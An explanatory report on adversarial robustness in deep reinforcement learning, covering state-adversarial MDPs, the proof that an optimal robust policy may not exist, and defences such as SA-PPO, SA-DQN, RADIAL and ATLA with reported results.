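# Whether a best policy exists against adversarial observations in deep reinforcement learning, and how strict robustness constraints can be

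## Agents that act on altered observations: the problem as posed by 2020

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions based on an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings. How well the agent does depends on how closely the observation matches its actual situation. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The error may be sensor noise, or an adversary may have chosen it to cause harm.

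A designer would like a policy that performs best against the worst alterations of the agent's observations, whatever state the agent starts in. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a policy does not always exist. Without one, there is no obvious standard for setting a strict robustness requirement.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of sequential decision-making under chance. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R and transition probabilities p. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and receives the reward R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

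A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and in general it can depend on the whole history of states and actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state s and picks action a with probability π(a | s). A deterministic stationary policy always picks the same action in a given state.

Later rewards count for less than early ones. The discounted return is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 100. The value function V_π(s) is the return that policy π earns on average from state s. The best attainable values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, one line for each state:

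V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

In words, the best value from s is what the best action earns now, plus the discounted best value of wherever it leads.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), gives a small example. From the state "start", the action "left" leads to the state "good" and the action "right" leads to the state "bad". Every action from "good" or "bad" leads back to "start". The reward is 1 for leaving "good" and 0 for every other move. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation gives values of about 4.74 from "start", 5.26 from "good" and 4.26 from "bad", and the best policy is to go left at "start".

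An ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a stationary, deterministic policy that is best from every state. Grand-Clément's proof begins by applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any guess at the values. Each application shrinks the distance between two guesses to at most γ times what it was, so repeating it makes every guess converge to a single solution V. A policy π that picks an action attaining the maximum in each state then has V as its value function.

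No other policy does better, even one with memory. If another policy acts for one step from s and then receives V(s′) for the state it reaches, its total is at most V(s), because V(s) is already the maximum over actions. The same bound holds after n steps, with the final value multiplied by γⁿ. As n grows, that term vanishes and only the policy's own return remains, so this return is also at most V(s). Choosing actions at random does not help either, since an average over actions cannot exceed the best of them.

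The maximum in the line for s involves only the agent's action at s, so choosing well in one state never forces a worse choice in another.

### What DQN and PPO learn

An Atari game has too many possible screens to solve the Bellman equation state by state. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to approximate the solution. Their deep Q-network (DQN) takes the last four frames of the game as input and outputs, for each action, an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′), where r and s′ are a reward and a next state from the agent's own play. This target comes from the Bellman equation for state-action pairs. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so its policy is deterministic.

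*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly. The network outputs a probability distribution over actions. After the agent has played for a while, gradient steps raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A large step can wreck the policy, so PPO clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for instance at 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move further in one update.

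Neither training objective contains a term for deliberately altered inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms on four Atari games. They shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that most undermined the agent's preferred action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more, even though the altered image was identical to the original once converted to the usual 8-bit format. DQN agents were the most vulnerable. Attacks computed on a different agent for the same game also worked, though less well.

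Zhang and colleagues later allowed a shift of 1/255 and reduced a DQN agent's Pong score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The weakness persists. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on agents for a lunar lander and a highway simulator. Robustness varied widely between the two environments, and some common defences did more damage than the attacks.

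### The state-adversarial MDP

Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) to study such attacks in general. In an SA-MDP, an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state.

1. The process is in a true state s, which the adversary sees.
2. The adversary picks an observation o from a set B(s) and shows it to the agent.
3. The agent, which sees only o, picks an action a with probability π(a | o).
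4. The process moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and pays R(s, a, s′). Both depend on s and not on o.

The perturbation set B(s) limits which observations the adversary can show the agent in state s. Without this limit, the adversary could show the same observation in every state, leaving the agent with no information about the true state. In experiments, B(s) usually contains every point whose coordinates each differ from those of s by at most a budget epsilon. Zhang and colleagues set epsilon to 1/255 for Atari images. For simulated robots, they set it between 0.05 and 0.075 in most PPO and DDPG tests on normalised readings, with larger budgets for a few tasks.

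When the policy π is fixed, finding the adversary that hurts it most is an ordinary MDP in which the adversary makes the decisions. The states are the true states, and the adversary's actions at s are the observations in B(s). Showing o leads to s′ with probability Σ_a π(a | o) p(s′ | s, a), because the agent's reaction to o is part of the randomness the adversary faces. The adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The existence theorem for ordinary MDPs therefore applies to the adversary. For any stationary policy, a single adversary does the most harm from every state, and neither memory nor random choice would make it stronger.

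The agent's expected return against that adversary is the policy's worst-case value, here W_π(s). It satisfies a recursion of the Bellman kind, with a minimum over observations where the earlier equation had a maximum over actions:

W_π(s) = min_{o ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | o) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ W_π(s′) ]

As before, applying the right-hand side to any two guesses shrinks the distance between them by a factor of γ. So anyone who can list the states can compute W_π by starting from zeros and repeatedly updating each state's value until the values converge.

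Suppose the adversary in the example above may show "good" when the true state is "start", and "bad" when the true state is "good". It may also show the true state at any time. The table lists four policies by the actions they take on seeing "start", "good" and "bad".

| Policy | Value from "start", no adversary | Worst-case value from "start" | Same action throughout each B(s)? |
|---|---|---|---|
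| left, left, left | 4.74 | 4.74 | yes |
| left, left, right | 4.74 | 4.74 | no |
| left, right, right | 4.74 | 0 | no |
| right, right, right | 0 | 0 | yes |

Three of these policies are Bellman-optimal, meaning they are best from every state when nobody alters the observations. In that case the actions at "good" and "bad" make no difference, so there is no reason to prefer one of the three. Under attack, "left, right, right" earns nothing from "start" because the adversary shows "good" every time, so the agent goes right and lands in "bad".

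With a neural network and image inputs, researchers cannot run the sweep, so they use particular attacks that search for a harmful observation. Apart from sampling noise, the score under any one attack is an upper bound on the worst-case score, and it can be well above the worst case. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent to control Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent averaged 3,168 without an attack, but scored 1,799 under an attack that relied on its own value estimates and 734 under the most damaging of the five attacks they tried.

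The SA-MDP resembles two older models. In a partially observable MDP, the agent also sees imperfect observations. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probabilities of these observations are part of the environment, whereas in an SA-MDP they depend on the adversary's policy. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, but the transition probabilities are uncertain. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts the wider field by what the adversary controls: the transitions, outside forces on the system, the agent's actions, or its observations. The SA-MDP belongs to the last group.

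### The optimal robust policy

An optimal robust policy (ORP) is a policy π with W_π(s) ≥ W_ρ(s) for every state s and every other policy ρ, where each policy faces its own strongest adversary.

The important part of the definition is "every state". Grand-Clément distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for one given distribution of starting states, from a uniformly optimal policy, which is best for all of them at once. Uniform optimality is generally a much stronger requirement, but in an ordinary MDP the existence theorem guarantees a policy that meets it. Zhang and colleagues kept this requirement for the SA-MDP, where the theorem's proof no longer works. The equation for s in the worst-case recursion depends on the agent's behaviour at every observation in B(s), and the same observation may belong to the perturbation sets of several true states. Changing what the agent does when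 it sees o can therefore raise the worst-case value of one state and lower that of another.

### Three strict constraints

Most robust training maximises the return minus a weighted measure of fragility. A policy trained this way can stay fragile wherever that raises the return by more than the penalty. A strict robustness constraint has to hold at every state and for every allowed perturbation, however much it reduces the return. Such a constraint could require at least three different things, which are not equivalent even in the small example.

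**The action never changes.** For every s, the agent behaves the same on every observation in B(s) as on s. The adversary then has no effect, so the worst-case value equals the ordinary value. That value may still be poor, as "right, right, right" shows. "Start" and "good" must share an action because the adversary can show one for the other, and so must "good" and "bad". The policy must therefore behave the same in every state. The same happens in any connected continuous space if every point counts as a possible true state, because overlapping perturbation sets link each point to all the others. An agent can satisfy the constraint and still vary its behaviour only if the states that actually occur fall into groups whose perturbation sets do not overlap. In practice, researchers check the states that an agent visits. Zhang and colleagues report an action certification rate, the share of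 time steps at which they can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the action.

**The worst-case value never falls below a floor.** For some number d, W_π(s) ≥ d at every state. This permits harmless changes of action. The policy "left, left, right" changes its action when the adversary shows "bad" in place of "good", yet it meets any floor up to 4.26, the value from "bad". *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) includes a floor of this kind in the training problem. It maximises the ordinary return subject to a worst-case return of at least d, and raises the weight on robustness whenever the policy falls short. That floor applies to the average over starting states, so the agent can meet it and still do badly from some of them. A floor at every state is stricter, and no policy can meet it if,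 at some state, the chosen d exceeds the best worst-case value that any policy attains there.

One constraint requires a policy's worst-case value to stay within a tolerance δ ≥ 0 of the best attainable at every state. Let W°(s) be the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves from s, where different states may call for different policies. A policy π then satisfies the constraint if W_π(s) ≥ W°(s) − δ for every s. Unlike a common floor, this requirement is lower in states where little is attainable. Grand-Clément's counterpart for ordinary MDPs is the uniformly ε-optimal policy, and in those MDPs some policy always achieves a tolerance of zero. In an SA-MDP, a policy that achieves δ = 0 is by definition an ORP. If there is no ORP, every policy falls short of W°(s) at some state, and the designer has to find out how large δ must be before any policy qualifies.

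## 2020: a three-state example with no optimal robust policy

Zhang and colleagues settled the existence question with a counterexample small enough to solve by hand. It proves their Theorems 3 and 4. As before, W_π(s) is the worst-case value of policy π from state s.

- Theorem 3: there is an SA-MDP with a randomizing stationary policy π such that no deterministic stationary policy ρ has W_ρ(s) ≥ W_π(s) at every state s.
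- Theorem 4: there is an SA-MDP in which no stationary policy, randomizing or deterministic, is an ORP.

Neither situation can arise in an ordinary finite MDP.

### The example and its values

The environment has three states and two actions, and nothing in it happens by chance.

| True state | Action A1 | Action A2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | stay, reward 0 | move to S2, reward 1 |
| S2 | stay, reward 1 | move to S3, reward 0 |
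| S3 | stay, reward 1 | move to S1, reward 0 |

The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, the most any policy can earn. The adversary may show the agent any of the three states, whatever the true state is.

The transition table in Zhang and colleagues' appendix contradicts the rewards printed below it. For instance, A1 leads from S2 to S3 in the table, but the reward for A1 in S2 applies only if the process stays in S2. The version above reproduces all the values in the appendix. Kaplowitz and colleagues also read the example this way when they reworked it in 2026. In their proof, A1 keeps the agent in S3 for a reward of 1, and A2 moves it out of S3 for a reward of 0.

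In every state, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. The Bellman-optimal policy always picks the rewarded action, which is A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 and S3. Its return from every state is 100 without an adversary and 0 under attack. When the true state is S1, the adversary shows S2, so the agent picks A1 and stays in S1 with no reward. When the true state is S2 or S3, the adversary shows S1, so the agent picks A2 and moves to another state with no reward.

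The same attack defeats any deterministic policy that uses both actions. Some observation makes the agent choose A1 and another makes it choose A2, so in each state the adversary shows whichever one triggers the worthless action. Six of the eight deterministic policies fail in this way, and the other two ignore the observation.

"Always A1" never leaves the state it starts in. It earns 0 from S1 and 100 from S2 or S3.

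The policy "always A2" cycles through the three states and earns a reward of 1 only when it leaves S1, once every three steps. Its value v from S1 satisfies v = 1 + 0.99³ v, so v = 1/(1 − 0.99³), or about 33.7. The same rewards start one step later from S3, where the value is about 33.3, and two steps later from S2, where it is about 33.0.

Finally, the agent can flip a fair coin at every step to choose its action. It has an even chance of taking the rewarded action in any state, so on average it earns 0.5 per step and 50 in total from any starting state. The adversary cannot lower this, because the agent behaves the same way whatever it observes.

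### The proof that no stationary policy is best from every state

Suppose that some stationary policy π were an ORP.

1. "Always A1" has a worst-case value of 100 from S2, so π must have at least that. No policy can earn more than 100, so W_π(S2) = 100.
2. To average 100, the agent must receive a reward of 1 at every step with certainty. In S2 only A1 pays. So π must choose A1 with probability 1 on every observation that the adversary can show in S2.
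3. The adversary can show all three states in S2. Hence π chooses A1 with certainty on every observation, which makes it "always A1".
4. "Always A1" earns 0 from S1, where the coin flip earns 50. So π is not an ORP, which contradicts the assumption.

This proves Theorem 4. The agent must sometimes choose A2 to leave S1, but any chance of choosing A2 lowers its reward in S2.

Putting a maximum in front of the worst-case recursion, so that each state's equation picks the best response to the worst observation, does not find an ORP in this example. The equations give a value of 100 from every state, but the value for S1 requires the agent to play A2 whatever it sees, and the value for S2 requires it to play A1 whatever it sees. The agent cannot do both because it must follow the same rule for a given observation in either state.

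### Why randomizing can beat every deterministic policy

The values from S1 are enough to prove Theorem 3. Starting there, the coin flip earns 50 and the best deterministic policy, "always A2", earns about 33.7, so no deterministic policy matches the coin flip at every state. From S2 and S3, however, "always A1" earns twice as much as the coin flip.

Randomizing gains nothing in an ordinary MDP, where the agent knows its state. In the example, the agent cannot tell which state it is in, and if its action depends deterministically on the observation, the adversary can steer it. Always taking the same action prevents this, but that action is wrong in at least one state. Randomizing gives the rewarded action in each state some chance of being chosen. This works because the adversary picks the observation before the agent draws its action, so it may know the probabilities but not the result.

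An anonymous conference reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the SA-MDP is a zero-sum game between two players, and randomizing generally helps in such games. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, had already shown in 1994 that randomizing can help without an adversary. In its example, two states look identical to the agent. In one state, action A gives a reward of R and action B gives −R, and in the other the rewards are reversed. A correct action moves the agent to the other state, where the same action is wrong. A deterministic memoryless policy therefore receives R at most once and −R at every later step. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, its return is −98 at best, while choosing each action with equal probability gives an expected return of 0 from either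 state.

Singh and colleagues also gave an example in which no stationary policy maximizes the value of every state. Two states again look identical, but the best action is A in one and B in the other. The basic difficulty is therefore older than the SA-MDP, and it arises whenever one rule has to cover states that require different actions. In an SA-MDP, the adversary also chooses which states look alike, and it does so knowing the agent's policy.

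A fair coin is not the best choice of probabilities in the three-state example. Let q be the probability of A2. A policy could use a different q for each observation, but the adversary can pick one observation and show it forever. The policy then does no better than one that uses that observation's q throughout. So for every stationary policy there is one with a single q that does at least as well from every state. Its values solve three linear equations, with γ = 0.99:

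V(S1) = (1 − q) γ V(S1) + q [1 + γ V(S2)]

V(S2) = (1 − q) [1 + γ V(S2)] + q γ V(S3)

V(S3) = (1 − q) [1 + γ V(S3)] + q γ V(S1)

| Probability q of A2 | Worst-case value from S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ("always A1") | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |
| 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| 0.5 (coin flip) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 ("always A2") | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

With q = 0.1, the agent does better than the coin flip from all three states. It stays in each state for ten steps on average, so it leaves S1 fairly soon and then spends about twenty steps in S2 and S3, where it picks the rewarded action nine times out of ten. No stationary policy has a return above about 60.7 from S1.

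The trade-off is steep. Raising the probability of A2 from q = 0 to q = 0.01 lowers the expected return by about 15 from S2 and 29 from S3. An agent in S3 eventually enters S1 and then needs a hundred steps on average to leave.

### How far the result reaches

Theorem 4 concerns one particular kind of optimality, and it is easy to read too much into it.

Good robust policies can exist even when no single policy is best from every state. In this example, the policy with q = 0.1 guarantees at least 60.7 from every state against any adversary, whereas the Bellman-optimal policy guarantees nothing. A designer who knows that the agent will start in S1 can choose the policy that is best from S1. Han, Su and colleagues (2022) proved in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* that teams of agents may also have no optimal robust policy. They also showed that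 a best policy exists in finite problems if policies are judged only on their average over starting states.

A single counterexample is enough to prove that an ORP "does not always exist", so the theorem does not show that non-existence is typical. Many SA-MDPs do have an ORP. In the earlier example with the states "start", "good" and "bad", the policy "left, left, left" earns as much under attack as the best policy earns without an attack, so no other policy can beat it from any state.

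The counterexample also uses an extreme perturbation set. B(s) is the whole state space, whereas in applications it usually contains only observations close to s.

But the proof still works if the adversary can show far fewer observations than the whole state space. Step 2 forces the agent to play A1 on every observation that the adversary can show in S2. If the adversary can also show one of those observations in S1, it can do so at every step, and the agent earns 0. The coin flip still earns 50 from S1, so there is no ORP. The same argument works with S3 in place of S2.

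Now suppose that B(S1) shares no observation with B(S2) or B(S3). The agent can then play A2 on everything in B(S1) and A1 on everything else, earning 100 from every state. So with these states and rewards, an ORP exists exactly when the adversary cannot produce an observation that fits both S1 and another state. Confusing S2 with S3 does no harm, because A1 is the right action in both.

A small budget therefore does not guarantee an ORP by itself. In the example, the existence of an ORP depends on whether the adversary can make the agent confuse states that need different actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* that few states in complex tasks are close enough to the boundary between such states for this to happen, and they prove that an ORP exists when none are.

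Theorem 4 also covers only policies that react to the current observation. An agent with memory can sometimes do far better when its observations are ambiguous. In the two-state environment by Singh and colleagues, an agent that alternates between A and B loses R at most once, on the first step, and earns R on every later step. Zhang and colleagues suggested history-dependent policies for further work, and Kaplowitz and colleagues later proved that some SA-MDPs have no ORP even when policies can use memory.

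### What a designer loses when setting a constraint

In an ordinary MDP, some policy achieves the best value at every state, so a designer can require that value. If a trained agent falls short, the cause is the training or the network.

In the three-state example, the best worst-case values that stationary policies can reach are about 60.7 from S1 and 100 from both S2 and S3. These are the W°(s) values in the tolerance constraint. No single stationary policy reaches all three, because the only one that reaches 100 from S2 earns 0 from S1. If an agent earns 85 from S2, we can't tell from that value alone whether the shortfall of 15 comes from poor training or is necessary for the agent to be able to leave S1. Li and colleagues refer to this lack of a clear standard when they write that the possible lack of an ORP poses "challenges in setting strict robustness constraints".

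The designer also cannot set a floor for each state independently, because whether one floor is achievable depends on the others. A floor of 60 from S1 and a floor of 95 from S2 are each achievable on their own, but no stationary policy meets both. A single floor for all states avoids this problem, and in the example any floor up to about 60.7 is achievable. But the policy that meets the highest floor earns only 65.9 from S2, where another policy guarantees 100.

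If "the same action" means the same probabilities, every policy in the table of probabilities satisfies the requirement that the action never change, so this requirement gives even less guidance.

Even ranking two policies requires a judgement about which states matter. The agent earns more from S2 and S3 with q = 0.01 than with q = 0.1, but less from S1. Someone who expects the agent to start in S2 would therefore prefer q = 0.01, while someone who fears that it will get stuck in S1 would prefer q = 0.1.

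## 2020 to 2022: penalties and adversarial training in place of an optimum

Since a policy that is best from every state may not exist, researchers pursued the more modest aim of training policies that lose little under attack. Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on that loss and derived training penalties from it. Others trained agents against adversaries that learn. These methods work whether or not an ORP exists, but they do not determine how much loss a designer should tolerate.

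### A limit on the loss under attack

Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues compares a policy's ordinary value V_π(s) with its worst-case value W_π(s):

max_s [ V_π(s) − W_π(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{o ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(· | s), π(· | o) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ / (1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if no action has a nonzero probability in both sets. The theorem therefore bounds the loss in terms of the largest change in action probabilities that any allowed observation can cause.

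The proof treats the attacked agent as an unattacked agent with a different policy. In state s, this policy acts as the original policy would on the observation the adversary shows there. An inequality from earlier work on constrained policy optimization limits the difference in return between any two policies. The 1 in the brackets accounts for different rewards in the same states, and the term γ/(1 − γ)² arises because a changed action also changes which states the agent reaches later.

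With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900), or about 19,800. The discounted return is always between 0 and 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The limit is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.005.

In the three-state example, suppose the agent picks A2 with probability 0.105 when it sees S1 and 0.1 when it sees S2 or S3. These probabilities differ by at most 0.005, so the theorem's upper bound on the loss is 99. Solving the equations for the strongest adversary shows that the value starting from S1 drops from 61.8 to 59.6, a loss of about 2, with slightly smaller losses from S2 and S3.

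Other environments come much closer to the limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until its first mistake and nothing afterwards. It makes no mistakes on true observations, but the adversary can show it a false observation on which it errs with probability 0.005. Its return then falls from 100 to about 67, or to 16 if the probability of error is 0.05. No theorem can rule out such losses without assumptions about the environment.

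For a deterministic policy, the distance is either 0 or 1, so the theorem gives a limit of 0 if no allowed observation changes the action, and 19,800 otherwise.

### From the theorem to a penalty

Zhang and colleagues used the theorem as a reason to penalize changes in behaviour during training. They called the resulting methods SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN.

When PPO controls a robot, the network outputs the mean μ(s) of a normal distribution over actions. The covariance matrix Σ is the same in every state. The total variation distance is hard to compute for most distributions, but it is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. For two normal distributions with the same covariance, KL depends only on the means, which gives the penalty

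R_PPO = ½ Σ_s max_{o ∈ B(s)} ( μ(o) − μ(s) )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( μ(o) − μ(s) )

Training minimizes the usual PPO loss plus κ times this penalty. The outer sum covers only the states the agent visited, whereas the theorem takes a maximum over all states. A small penalty therefore guarantees nothing about unvisited states, and the total can be low even if a few visited states are fragile. The guarantee would also be very strict. With a single action dimension, keeping the distance below 0.005 by this route means no perturbation may move the mean by more than 0.01 standard deviations.

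Computing the penalty requires finding the observation in B(s) that changes the action most. Ordinary gradient ascent cannot start from s, because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either added noise to the gradient steps or used a convex relaxation of the network. The noisy steps find a harmful observation, but perhaps not the worst one. The relaxation replaces each nonlinear unit with simpler constraints and gives an upper bound on the penalty over all of B(s).

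DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a deterministic policy for continuous actions, so even a tiny change of action would give a distance of 1 between the action distributions. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding normally distributed noise to the action. For small changes, the distance is then proportional to the gap between the actions π(s) and π(o), and SA-DDPG penalizes this gap.

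For DQN, let a*(s) be the action with the highest estimate at s. The penalty is

R_DQN = Σ_s max { max_{o ∈ B(s)} max_{a ≠ a*(s)} [ Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*(s)) ], −c }

The inner expression is positive if some allowed observation makes another action look better than a*(s). If a*(s) leads by at least the small margin c for every observation in B(s), the term stays at −c, and widening the lead does not lower it further.

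The weight κ sets the trade-off between ordinary performance and stability. Zhang and colleagues searched values from 0.003 to 1 for PPO, from 0.005 to 0.02 for DQN, and from 0.1 to 1,000 for DDPG, depending on the task. The theorem does not determine κ, and no value of κ corresponds to a stated worst-case return.

### Why a hard version of the penalty fails

A designer might instead require that the action never change within any perturbation set. If chains of small perturbations link the whole state space, a deterministic policy must then take the same action in every state, because each state in a chain must share its action with the next.

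With a budget of 0.05, twenty steps connect the two ends of the interval from 0 to 1. If Atari pixels are scaled to the same interval and the budget is 1/255, 255 steps are enough to turn any screen into any other.

Randomizing the policy helps only a little if Theorem 5 is to be informative. Changes in action probabilities add up along the chain, so a limit of 0.005 per step allows a change of at most 0.1 between the ends of the interval. An agent that should nearly always go left at 0 and right at 1 cannot stay within that limit.

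Most screens in an Atari chain never occur in play, so a penalty on visited states does not apply to them. The policy must still switch actions somewhere, but training can move the switch to a region the agent rarely visits. If there is no such region, some of the penalty remains.

### What the penalties achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested PPO on three simulated robots. They trained one group of agents normally, one with the penalty, and others with an older form of adversarial training, which attacks the agent's observations at half or all of the training steps. Each score below is an average over 50 episodes. The attack column gives the average under the most damaging of five attacks.

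| Robot (budget) | Training | No attack | Lowest score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | PPO | 3,168 | 734 |
| | PPO, half of steps attacked | 174 | 42 |
| | SA-PPO | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | PPO | 4,620 | 914 |
| | PPO, half of steps attacked | −11 | −12 |
| | SA-PPO | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid (0.075) | PPO | 5,271 | 884 |
| | PPO, half of steps attacked | 234 | 98 |
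| | SA-PPO | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The SA-PPO rows show the version that uses noisy gradient steps. The version that uses the convex relaxation scored lower under attack, for instance 4,690 on Humanoid. PPO results vary a lot between training runs, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the normal and penalized training at least 15 times per robot. The median and both quartiles of the scores under attack were higher with the penalty. On Humanoid, the penalty also raised scores without an attack across runs.

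The older adversarial training failed badly. Its agents barely learned the tasks, so their scores were low even without an attack.

SA-DDPG gave similar gains. In balancing an inverted pendulum, ordinary DDPG's score fell from 1,000 to 92 under attack, while SA-DDPG with convex relaxation stayed at 1,000. On Ant, a four-legged robot, DDPG scored 142 under attack and SA-DDPG scored 1,820.

On Atari games, the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255. It used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps towards an image that changes the agent's action. Each cell gives the score without the attack, then with it.

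| Game | DQN | DQN, half of frames attacked | SA-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / −21 | 10 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| Freeway | 34 / 0 | 25 / 0 | 30 / 30 |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,235 / 1,232 |

On a fourth game, RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored about 44,700 both with and without the attack. On Freeway, however, it scored 4 points below the 34 that ordinary DQN earned without an attack.

### The action certification rate

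An agent that scores well under PGD may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. With DQN, a convex relaxation can sometimes rule this out for a single time step. For each action a other than the preferred a*(s), it gives an upper bound on Q(o, a) − Q(o, a*(s)) over all o in B(s). If none of these bounds is positive, no allowed observation can change the action. The action certification rate measures how often this proof succeeds.

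The SA-DQN agents in the table had rates of 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98.4% on BankHeist and 47.5% on RoadRunner. Zhang and colleagues trained a second SA-DQN agent with PGD instead of convex relaxation. It also kept its perfect Pong score under attack, but its rate was zero. A low rate therefore does not prove that an attack exists, because the bounds may be loose.

When every step of an episode has a certificate, the adversary cannot affect that episode, so its return is certified too. The guarantee does not extend to other starting conditions. Each step without a certificate multiplies the number of courses the episode could take. Twenty such steps with three possible actions each allow about 3.5 billion courses.

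### RADIAL: penalizing the changes that matter

The DQN penalty treats a switch between two equally good actions as a fault. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced a method called RADIAL that largely avoids this. It minimizes a weighted average of the ordinary loss and an adversarial loss. For DQN, the adversarial loss at a state s where the agent took action a is

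Σ_y D(y) · max { 0, Q_high(y) − Q_low(a) + ½ D(y) }, with D(y) = max { 0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y) }

Here Q_high and Q_low are the upper and lower bounds on the estimates over B(s). The first factor, D(y), is how much worse action y is than action a. The second factor measures how far the range for y overlaps the range for a, plus a safety margin.

Suppose the chosen action has an estimate of 10, two others have estimates of 9.9 and 4, and perturbations can move every estimate by up to 4. Each alternative contributes the gap between its estimate and the chosen action's, multiplied by their overlap. The action at 9.9 has the larger overlap but contributes only 0.1 × 7.95, or about 0.8, while the action at 4 contributes 6 × 5 = 30. With the same ranges, the SA-DQN penalty would depend only on the action at 9.9.

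Oikarinen and colleagues trained their agents for a budget of 1/255 and then attacked them with larger ones. On Pong at 5/255, RADIAL kept a perfect score of 21, while SA-DQN fell to −19.75. On RoadRunner at 3/255, RADIAL scored 39,560 and SA-DQN 20,170. However, SA-DQN had a higher action certification rate on Pong at 1/255, at 100% against RADIAL's 89.4%.

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore proposed another measure, the greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses the bounds to list the actions that an attack might cause and takes the one with the lowest estimated value. On RoadRunner, SA-DQN scored 44,300 under PGD at 1/255 but 0 on this measure, while RADIAL scored 45,770. Part of the gap may come from loose bounds, which add actions that no attack can cause.

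The greedy measure is not a guaranteed lower limit either, because the action that looks worst now need not lead to the worst future. Oikarinen and colleagues compared it with an exhaustive search on a short stretch of Freeway. The results matched in every episode at three of the five budgets, but at the other two the greedy measure was too high in 3 of 40 episodes.

### Training against an adversary that learns

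A smooth network does not protect an agent whose plan is fragile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) illustrated this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, using a small grid with a goal and several traps. They solved the grid exactly, without a neural network, yet an adversary that could show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its true one repeatedly drove it into a trap.

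Finding the strongest adversary against a fixed policy is an ordinary MDP, so reinforcement learning can search for it. The 2021 paper used PPO to train a second network that outputs a perturbation, and clipped the perturbation to fit B(s). This attack lowered an ordinary PPO agent's score on Ant from 5,687 to −872, meaning that the robot moved backwards. The strongest attack from 2020 had lowered that score to 268.

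Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) turns this attack into a training method. The agent and the adversary take turns learning, each while the other is held fixed. When the adversary is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which past observations can help it work out the true state. On the grid, a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the effect of a fixed adversary. For the robots, Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried recurrent agents, whose long short-term memory (LSTM) networks carry information from earlier steps.

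The table gives the lowest score under six kinds of attack, including the learned attack. For each entry, the researchers trained 21 agents and reported the result for the one with median robustness.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −872 | −660 |
| PPO with memory | 784 | 1,259 | −513 | −886 |
| SA-PPO | 1,076 | 2,908 | 2,511 | 3,028 |
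| ATLA without memory | 976 | 2,213 | 33 | 2,170 |
| ATLA with memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 716 | 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and the SA penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 3,765 | 4,806 |

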